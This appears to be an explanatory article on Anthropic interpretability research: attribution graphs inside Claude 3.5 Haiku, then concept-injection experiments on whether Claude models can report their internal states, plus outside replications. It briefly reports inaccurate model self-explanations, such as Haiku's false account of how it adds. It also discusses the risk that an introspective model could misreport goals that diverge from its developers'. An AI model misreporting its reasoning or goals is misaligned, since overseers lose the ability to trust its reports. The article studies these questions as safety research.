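# Jack Lindsey's research at Anthropic on model biology and introspection in language models

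## Attribution graphs and what they showed inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, March 2025

Jack Lindsey is a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, and studies what happens inside those models as they produce text. According to his profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, he took his doctorate at Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience before joining Anthropic, where he now leads a "Model Psych" team.

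Lindsey works in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. Engineers choose an algorithm to train a language model rather than writing its abilities by hand. The algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until the model predicts text well, and nobody knows beforehand what procedures those numbers will implement. On 27 March 2025, Anthropic published two long companion papers on how to identify these procedures. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) set out a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released the previous October. The same 27 people wrote both papers, and Lindsey was lead author of the second.

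The "biology" in the title is an analogy: a simple training algorithm produces intricate mechanisms, much as evolution's simple principles produce intricate organisms. The authors therefore work rather like biologists who examine a specimen under a new microscope and describe what they find before anyone has a general theory. They compare the units they look for inside the model to cells, but warn that these units, unlike cells, are not well defined. A model is also easier to study than a brain. Lindsey (2026), in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, a podcast interview with his father, said he left neuroscience partly because experimenters can record only some neurons for a limited time and have to coax the animal into doing the task. With a language model, they can record everything as often as they like.

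### What a transformer computes

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It takes in text as tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and produces one new token at a time. At each token position, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it. A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and the attention pattern sets how much each position draws on each of the others. The MLP works on each position separately, using many artificial neurons. After the last layer, the network uses the stream at the final position to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations.

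Interpreting a model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept across many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. This is called superposition.

### From transcoder to graph

Ameisen and colleagues got round this by training a substitute for the MLPs, the cross-layer transcoder. Its units are features, and the training pushes it to have only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that each will stand for one recognisable concept. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The encoder turns it into feature activations:

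$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is one feature's pattern, and multiplying it by the stream measures how strongly that pattern is present. JumpReLU sets the result to zero unless it clears a threshold. The decoder then estimates what the real MLP at layer $\ell$ would have put out:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

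The sum makes the transcoder cross-layer. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training minimises the squared error between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true output, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes.

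The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder substituted for all the MLPs. On its own, it is a mediocre copy. In a test on a small 18-layer research model, the replacement's top next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test used prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. The 50% figure is still cited, for example in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but it applies to the 18-layer model, not to Haiku.

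To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore patch the copy so that it matches the original model exactly. They run the original on the prompt and freeze the copy's attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at the values from that run. They also add an error node at each layer and position, a correction equal to the transcoder's error. The patched copy then reproduces every activation and output of the original on that prompt. However, nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the copy may still produce the same values through different mechanisms.

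With so much held fixed, one feature's direct influence on another becomes linear, and the authors can define the strength of an arrow between them. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear route from the source's decoder to the target's encoder, including routes through the frozen attention. A target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

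This example uses invented numbers and a residual stream with two entries, far fewer than a real one has. Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and adds the vector (0.5, 0.2) to the residual stream per unit of activation. A later "say Austin" feature has the encoder pattern (0.6, 1.0). The linear weight between them is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.5, so the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.2 and an error node adds −0.2, the total input is 3. With a threshold of 1.5, "say Austin" is active. Without the "Texas" feature, the total falls to 1 and "say Austin" is inactive.

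The attribution graph maps all of these edges, from the prompt's tokens to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions. Pruning keeps the nodes that most affect the output, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand to make the diagrams in the papers, which the authors call "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

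Because a graph describes the copy, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, researchers weaken or strengthen a group of features in the original model and see whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, predicted influence and measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. Ameisen and colleagues call the checks on their case studies very coarse. They usually changed whole groups of features at once and picked the layer where the effect was largest, and their interventions held attention patterns fixed.

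### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin in training.

The graph contained both a two-step path and a direct one. "Dallas" features fed "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "say Austin", and an edge also ran directly from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features instead, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

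In the most persuasive test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain that answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Some part of the model looks up the capital of whichever state is represented in the middle step. Some replacements that were not US states also worked, but the researchers had to inject them more strongly.

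This result has held up in another model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free code for drawing the graphs on open models. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported in a joint post with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode that Google's small Gemma-2-2B shows the same Texas step, again alongside shortcuts. The replication used a similar prompt and its authors included the method's inventors, but the model came from a different company.

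### Rhymes planned at the line break

Claude 3.5 Haiku produces one word at a time, and Lindsey and colleagues expected it to write rhyming verse by improvising, looking for a rhyme only near the end of the line. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token, before the model began the second line of the poem. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" several tokens before the rhyme, so the planned ending influenced the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also tried the intervention at each token of the prompt in turn, and it had an effect only at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected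 features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports planned-word features in only about half of the poems examined. Either the transcoder lacked features for the planned words in the other poems, or the model does not always plan.

Outsiders cannot rerun the experiment because Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary, and results on open models are mixed. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reported that Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "habit" but showed no sign of planning, since steering against the "habit" features did not change the earlier words. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that a feature for words rhyming with "night" was active on the newline in Gemma2 9B, but its counterpart in Llama 3.1 8B was not.

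Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, defined planning more strictly, requiring that a representation both cause a later word and shape the words that lead up to it. They tested the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on a noun still to come. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an", and features for "accountant" helped it do so. In couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

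The harshest test so far is Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which studied four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He replaced the entire residual stream at the newline with one from a near-identical poem that had a different rhyme. If the models stored a plan there, the rhyme should have changed. It did in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the swap. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition and not a refutation, which seems right, because he estimates that his models are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than Haiku. The evidence for planning in the carrot couplet is strong, but it is much less clear how common such planning is and whether size alone explains which models do it. None of these circuit studies goes above 14 billion parameters.

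### A sum and its explanation

For 36+59 the graph showed several calculations running side by side. One pathway worked out the rough size of the answer, somewhere near 92. Another dealt only with final digits, through what the authors call a lookup-table feature, active when a number ending in 6 meets one ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model confidently answered 98: the tens digit survived and the ones digit changed. (Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, which fits no neat story, as they point out.)

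When Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but nothing in the graph resembled it. The team also traced the answer within this longer conversation and found the same parallel pathways as before. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from human descriptions, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no access to the procedure it uses. The mismatch is directly relevant to Lindsey's later work, in which he planted a known pattern in a model's activations, a method called concept injection, to test whether a model can ever report its internal state correctly.

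The lookup tables may be partly a product of the transcoders. Other researchers have evidence that transformers place numbers on a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues concede that transcoders can "shatter" such a shape into many separate features. They also stress that a graph traces one sum, not a general method for adding. Even if the model does use a helix, its explanation of how it adds would still be wrong, because that method doesn't carry a 1 either.

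### Why a model makes up an answer

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it had no record of him. The attribution graph suggested that the model declines by default, because features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant feed into a group of "can't answer" features. Familiar names turn this default off. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" group, and the model answered basketball.

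Interventions mostly agreed with the attribution graph. Turning up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a sport, apparently at random, and in one case it named chess. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question, and the researchers had to push features well beyond their natural strength to get interesting effects. They took this as a sign that they had found only part of the circuit.

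"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" offers an explanation for one hallucination. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they were suppressing the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less familiar name who co-wrote the study, it had declined without intervention. So the circuit seems to respond to how familiar a name is, which is a poor guide to whether the model knows what the person wrote. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether this counts as the model knowing what it knows.

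### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the cases that worked and call them existence proofs drawn from a biased sample, so the paper is not a survey of how Haiku usually thinks.

Some of the method's failures follow from its design. Because attention is frozen, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. For a multiple-choice question on the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the token "B" in the list of options, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Error nodes can also dominate a graph. On a request for password-stealing software typed in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

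*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about the features themselves. It argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", and builds usable attribution graphs directly from MLP neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had allowed for that possibility, but in their comparison transcoders did clearly better than neurons. In the newer paper, one set of transcoders accounted for the model's output better than the neurons did at practical levels of sparsity, and another did not.

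The strongest outside criticism concerns faithfulness, meaning whether the copy gets its answers in the same way as the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the training objective rewards the transcoder for skipping steps. The longer write-up on the forum LessWrong, under the same title, describes a tiny network built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a table of answers and wrote them directly to the final output. A transcoder restricted to one layer at a time kept both steps.

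The cause is the penalty on active features, which depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. For N vectors of equal length, that length grows only as √N, so letting an early feature write to many later layers incurs a smaller penalty than activating new features in those layers.

It is less clear how much this matters in real models. On the text of the MIT software licence, the two kinds of transcoder produced different explanations of Gemma-2-2B's behaviour. The cross-layer version suggested pure memorisation, while the layer-by-layer version showed general grammatical features with some memorisation on top. The critics acknowledge that they cannot tell which is right without knowing the true circuit. One commenter replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked them to test for that. Another had tried a version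 of their proposed fix, penalising each layer's decoder separately, and saw little difference in how features spread across the layers. Ameisen and colleagues had already warned of the general problem in 2025, with an example in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features seemed to reinforce each other layer after layer, but the cross-layer graph did not show the interaction.

If the critics are right, the graphs mostly err by showing too few steps. The direct edge from Dallas to Austin is then more doubtful than the Texas step, which appeared despite this bias and which the California swap confirmed in Claude itself.

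## The October 2025 experiments on whether Claude can report its internal states

Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 looked like introspection, and only the attribution graph showed that it was wrong. Language models learn from text in which people constantly describe their own thoughts, so a model can write a convincing account of its inner workings whether or not it has any access to them. Follow-up questions can't show whether it has that access, because the model can make up those answers too.

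In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) put a known state into the model's activations and then asked the model what it noticed. If the answer matches what he put in, the model cannot simply be reciting a stock answer.

The idea came partly from a public demonstration in 2024, according to *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. Anthropic had released a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the representation of the Golden Gate Bridge amplified so much that the model brought every answer back to the bridge. The model mostly seemed unaware that anything was odd. But in one apple pie recipe, it wrote that the bridge would come into view after 30 minutes of baking, then broke off with "Whoops, let me start over". Lindsey wondered whether a model that can notice strange output could also notice the strange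 internal activity behind it.

### Four criteria

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria. The first is accuracy, and Haiku's explanation of how it adds numbers is inaccurate. The second is grounding, which means the report must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it may have learned the phrase in training rather than by inspecting its internal state.

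The third criterion, internality, requires the causal path from the model's internal state to its report to run inside the network, not through text the model has already written. Suppose researchers push a model to obsess about the sea, and after a few sentences about waves it remarks that it seems preoccupied with the sea. The remark is accurate and grounded, but anyone reading the output could have made it.

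The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to define. Lindsey requires the model to have represented something like "a thought about love", and not just the impulse to say the word. Suppose a model is asked what it is thinking about while researchers stimulate neurons that drive it to say "love". It begins "I am thinking about", as it would in any case, and the stimulation supplies the next word. The sentence is true, and no earlier output revealed the answer, but the model registered nothing about its own state before it said "love".

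He did not look for such a representation in the activations, which he calls an important limitation. His evidence that one exists is indirect and comes from how he phrased the question. When a model is asked whether it notices an unexpected thought, a tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Something in the network has to register that the thought is there, or at least that something is unusual.

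### How a thought gets into the model

To make a concept vector for a word $w$, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about $w$" and recorded the residual stream on the last token before its reply. He did the same for 100 baseline words, such as "desks", "fog" and "patience", and subtracted their average:

$$v_w^{\ell} = h^{\ell}(w) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b=1}^{100} h^{\ell}(b)$$

Here $h^{\ell}(w)$ is the recorded stream at layer $\ell$. The subtraction removes what all such prompts have in common and leaves what is particular to the word. Concept injection then adds a multiple of this vector back into the residual stream at the same layer, while the model is working on something else:

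$$x^{\ell} \rightarrow x^{\ell} + \alpha\, v_w^{\ell}$$

The main experiment used injection strengths $\alpha$ of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The 50 injected words included "dust", "trumpets", "secrecy" and "bread".

The examples reported in the press came from a different method, which subtracts the activations for one scenario from those for a closely matched one. For "betrayal", the two scenarios differed in whether a man keeps his friend's secret. Lindsey says he chose the scenarios and strengths for these examples, so the numbers below all come from the 50-word procedure.

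### One trial, from prompt to grade

In the opening message, the user says they are an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. After a prewritten "Ok" from the model, the user asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins at the blank line before this question and continues while the model writes its answer.

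In one trial, Lindsey injected "constellations" at strength 2. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it detected an injected thought and described a sudden awareness of constellations, "specifically Orion and the Big Dipper". Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. To pass, an answer had to be coherent, identify the concept correctly, and include a claim to have noticed an injected thought, either before the concept word or together with it.

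The rule about order enforces internality by excluding reports that the model could have based on its own earlier words. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, the model first denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", stopped, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. That answer fails because the word was already in the model's reply. An injection of "ocean" produced a clearer failure, in which the model reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

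### About one trial in five

Lindsey tested nine production Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. The two best, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, passed about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Each combination of model, layer and strength had 50 trials, so 20% is about ten successes. Picking the best of many combinations also inflates the figure a little.

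The control trials are evidence that the 20% detection rate was not the result of guessing. With nothing injected, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The prompt had told them that a thought would be injected in half the trials, so a model that guessed would often have said "yes". Zero in 100 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

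Most trials failed, and the type of failure depended on the injection strength. At low strength the model usually reported nothing. At high strength it showed what Lindsey calls "brain damage", in which the injected concept dominated its answer. Injecting "dust" led the model to describe a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At still higher strengths the text became garbled. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but also had some success with famous people, countries, concrete nouns and verbs.

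Post-training also made a large difference. Base models, which have only been pretrained, often reported injected thoughts when there were none, and none had more correct detections than false ones. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" models, which share a base model with the production versions but are post-trained to avoid refusals. Some had many false positives, but others detected injections better than their production counterparts, which suggests that some older production models underperformed because they were reluctant to attempt the task.

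Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, but success did not closely track capability among the other models, so the results don't establish a clear trend. VentureBeat reported that there was one, but Lindsey told Transformer that "there's not a clear trend line".

### Simpler explanations and their controls

An injected vector might make the model more likely to say "yes", or less sure of itself. To check for this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions to which the answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment and whether the model is a human. The number of "yes" answers did not rise. But most of these questions have obvious answers, so the control is less informative about questions on which a model has no settled view.

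Another possibility is that the vector makes the model more likely to talk about the concept, and that claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey changed the end of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the concept without claiming to have noticed anything. Opus 4.1 still detected and named the concept in 18% of 50 trials, so this possibility does not seem to explain the result.

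Random vectors also triggered detections, but only when they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. This suggests that the direction of the change matters, not just its size. However, the negatives of concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well at strength 4 as the concept vectors themselves. For both random and negative vectors, the words the model claimed to notice followed no pattern ("Pennsylvania" was one), and Lindsey suspects the model made them up. Detecting a change and identifying it may therefore be separate abilities.

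The model does much worse without the explanation at the start, which tells it what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. In one, the model described "architectural spaces" layered within its processing after an injection of "amphitheaters". *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), a paper by outside researchers, also found that wording matters. It reproduced the 20% rate in a small Llama model, but performance collapsed on closely related prompts.

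### Telling a thought from a sentence

Lindsey made his concept vectors from the model's activations on text, so injecting one might simply make the model behave as if it had read the word. To test this, he gave the model a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and injected an unrelated concept, such as "bread", on its tokens. In one version of the prompt he asked the model what word it thought about when it read the sentence, and in another he asked it to repeat the sentence.

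Sonnet 4 graded the reported "thought" by picking the most closely related word from a list of ten that included the injected one, so chance was 10%. The model also had to repeat the sentence exactly. All the models did well above chance at getting both tasks right for the same sentence and concept, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The models could therefore report the injected concept or repeat the sentence, depending on the request, so the injection had not overwritten the sentence.

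Lindsey does not find this very surprising. Earlier work had already shown that middle and late layers hold representations more abstract than the input words, and different attention heads could retrieve the words and the abstract representations. The experiment also requires the model to name a word, and a tendency to say "bread" could produce that answer, so it is weaker evidence of metacognitive representation than the detection test. The results also depend on the prompt. The Opus models did substantially worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

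### Disowning a word

Users can write the beginning of Claude's reply for it, which is called prefilling. Lindsey again asked Claude what word came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an irrelevant word, such as "bread". He then asked whether Claude had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude usually apologised and called it an accident.

A model could disown the prefilled word "bread" either by rereading the sentence and working out that the word is an unlikely response, or by consulting its earlier activations to see what it had been preparing to say. To distinguish these, Lindsey injected the "bread" vector on the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for having thought of it.

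The injection is "retroactive" only in a loose sense. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* explained that when a language model writes a new reply, it either processes the earlier conversation again or reuses stored results from the first time. Changing the activations at earlier positions changes the information available at later ones.

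Injecting a random word instead did not have the same effect, nor did injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the sentence, in case the vector had made it misread the text. The model's verdict therefore depends at least partly on its earlier activations. It is less clear whether those activations amount to an intention. One commenter on LessWrong suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the injection made the model less certain that the sentence was unrelated to bread. The copying check makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since a model can repeat a sentence exactly and still treat it as related to bread.

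### Thinking of aquariums on request

The remaining experiment tested control. Lindsey told the model to write out a given sentence and to think about aquariums, or not to think about them, while it did so. The output was the same in both cases. He then measured the cosine similarity between the activations $a$ on each token of the sentence and the concept vector $v$ for "aquariums":

$$\cos(a, v) = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

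The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it above baseline when told not to think about it, much as people tend to think of a white bear when they try not to. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports the same partial failure to suppress a thought, using a different method of reading the activations.

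Promising a reward or threatening a punishment for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Mentioning the word in a positive or negative sentence, such as "I often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller difference or none.

In the Claude 3 models, the representation was still above baseline in the final layer, where it could affect the next word, but in Opus 4.1 it had faded by that layer. Lindsey compares the Claude 3 result to a "motor impulse". He concedes that none of this may require introspective awareness as he defines it. A circuit that marks some words as worth attending to would produce the same pattern, and it would be useful for the ordinary task of talking about a topic on request.

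### Several narrow mechanisms

Opus 4.1 was best at both detecting injected thoughts and distinguishing them from text when they were injected at the same layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The prefill effect peaked slightly past the halfway point, and injecting at the two-thirds layer did not produce it. Lindsey concludes that the results don't all come from a single faculty of introspection. Different peak layers are imperfect evidence for separate mechanisms, because he made each vector at the layer where he injected it, so a peak may partly reflect where the model represents concepts most clearly. But the prefill and thought-versus-text experiments peaked at different layers even though they used the same vectors and nearly the same prompt.

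Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation is a set of separate circuits that each do one narrow job. One circuit could detect injected thoughts by flagging activations that are unusual for their context. It would have to be fairly sophisticated, because what counts as normal changes with the prompt. For the prefill test, he suggests attention heads that compare the prefilled word with the word the model had been about to produce. These would be useful for catching prefills in ordinary use, but nobody knows why training would have produced a detector for injected thoughts, since they don't occur in training.

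Lindsey seems drawn to both readings. He told VentureBeat that he could hardly believe the raw results, but also that he knew "some boring linear algebra mechanism" that would explain each one. A sceptical commenter on LessWrong compared the detection test to tapping someone on the shoulder and concluding that they must also be aware of their heartbeat. The criticism is fair, because injection shows that a model can sometimes report a pattern inserted from outside, and Lindsey agrees that it is unclear how this carries over to the states a model gets into by itself.

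### What Lindsey makes of the results

He lists other limits too. Each experiment used only one or a few prompt templates, and the concept vectors may carry meanings besides the intended one. The Claude models differ in so many ways that comparisons between them cannot isolate a cause. The experiments verify only that the model detected a thought and named it. They cannot show whether Opus 4.1 is right when it adds that the thought feels intrusive or claims an emotional reaction to it. It is also unclear whose states the model is reporting. In Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection*, Lindsey says that users are talking to a character the model is playing, and he leaves open whether the model ties particular internal states to that character.

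In 2025, Lindsey said, "Right now, you should not trust models when they tell you about their reasoning." But he thinks introspection could become valuable if it improves, because the many people who can't trace a circuit could learn how a model reached an answer by asking it. He also expected that training models specifically for introspection would take them to "a whole different level".

A model that can tell when its goals differ from its developers' could learn to misreport its own. Lindsey told Transformer that he suspects the benefits of introspection outweigh the risks. He also sees a danger in models that cannot introspect, since one part of a model could do something dangerous without another part detecting it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work on language models at Google DeepMind, agreed in a video review that good introspection could be very useful, but warned that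 it could also make models "better at being unsafe". If models become good at introspection, Lindsey expects interpretability researchers to spend less time dissecting mechanisms and more time building "lie detectors" to check what models report about themselves.

Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions for or against consciousness in Claude. Some philosophers distinguish access consciousness, meaning information that a system can use for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. Lindsey allows that his results could count as evidence for a form of access consciousness, but says they don't directly address phenomenal consciousness. Theories of consciousness also disagree about how much introspection matters. Higher-order theories require a conscious system to represent its own mental states, while theories that tie experience to biology may treat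 such representations as irrelevant. Lindsey told Axios that he avoids the term "self-awareness" because of its science-fiction overtones.

The Anthropic employee who posted the paper on LessWrong, and who had only commented on early drafts, was less reserved, calling it a "substantial update" towards recent models having some subjective experience. A commenter replied that a model could plausibly introspect in this way without having subjective experience.

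## Replications, criticisms and mechanisms of the introspection results, November 2025 to 2026

Nobody outside Anthropic can inject a vector into Claude, so other researchers checked Lindsey's results on open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Even the follow-up Lindsey co-authored used open models. These studies therefore can't show whether the Claude models released in 2026 do better than Opus 4.1, which detected and named about 20% of injected concepts.

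### Ruling out a bias towards "yes"

Lindsey had checked that injection did not make Claude answer "yes" to unrelated questions, but at least one small model fails the same check. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concept vectors into Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and compared its logits for "YES" and "NO" when asked whether it had detected an injected thought. The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised the "YES" logit relative to "NO" by 3.19, which alone would have looked like 97% accuracy. But the same injection raised it by 3.22 on unrelated questions to which the answer is no. The two shifts were almost identical across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the yes-or-no test gave no evidence about introspection in this model.

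Hahami and colleagues then asked questions that Llama could not answer correctly just by being more inclined to say "yes". They injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked which one, and Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. It also picked the more strongly injected of two sentences up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. Both results depended on injecting the vector in the first few of the model's 32 layers. Injecting that early is close to changing the words the model reads, so Llama may simply have picked the sentence that looked odd.

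### A signal that fades before the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) changed the timing of the injection. They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, only while it processed a prewritten opening exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. By then the only trace of the injection was in the stored results that attention uses to look back at earlier tokens, so the model could not be reacting to a continuing disturbance or to strange words of its own.

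The researchers measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes", which was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. In ordinary use, the model would therefore deny almost every injection. The researchers then added a passage to the opening message that explained how information from earlier tokens can reach later ones and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this passage, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

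They looked for the hidden signal with the logit lens, a technique that computes next-token probabilities from the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ at an earlier layer $\ell$ instead of after the last one:

$$p^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(x^{\ell})\right)$$

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, $W_U$ is the matrix that produces one logit per token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. Runs with and without an injection began to differ at about layer 48 of 64 and differed most around layers 58 to 62. The signal for "yes" dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

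The cached activations also carried information about which concept had been injected. The researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice of number at layer 62, so a tendency to say the injected word would not have helped. With the best prompt, the readout identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". The mutual information between the injected concept and the chosen one was 1.66 bits, compared with $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits for perfect identification.

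Results from the other prompts make it unlikely that the model learned how to introspect by reading the explanation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of wording and background text, and scored each by averaging the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers. The accurate description of the injection, with the explanatory passage, scored 70%. A false description, in which the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights, scored 84% with the same passage. A vague question about whether any concept seemed salient also scored 84%, with meaningless filler in place of the explanation. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory passage lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

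The model's uncertainty may also account for some of the effect. Injection barely changed its answers to plain factual questions, but shifted its answers to questions it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. The experiment shows that a model can hold information about an injection that does not appear in its final answer, and that the right prompt can bring some of it out. It does not explain why a particular prompt works.

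### Training a model to report injections

Lindsey expected that training specifically for introspection would improve it greatly. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) tested this by fine-tuning open models to report injections. The first version of the paper, titled *Training Introspective Behavior*, used DeepSeek-7B and 40 training concepts. The injection lasted one token at the end of the prompt, so the model had to carry the information forward as it wrote.

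Before training, DeepSeek-7B detected 1.2% of injections and had a false-positive rate of 6.7%. After training, at the best injection strength, it detected 95% of injections of 20 new concepts, and it both detected and correctly named 85% (17 of 20). It had no false positives in 60 control trials, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Raising the strength left detection at 95% but reduced correct naming to 55%. Some of the wrong answers were concepts from the training list; for example, the model reported "origami" as "lie".

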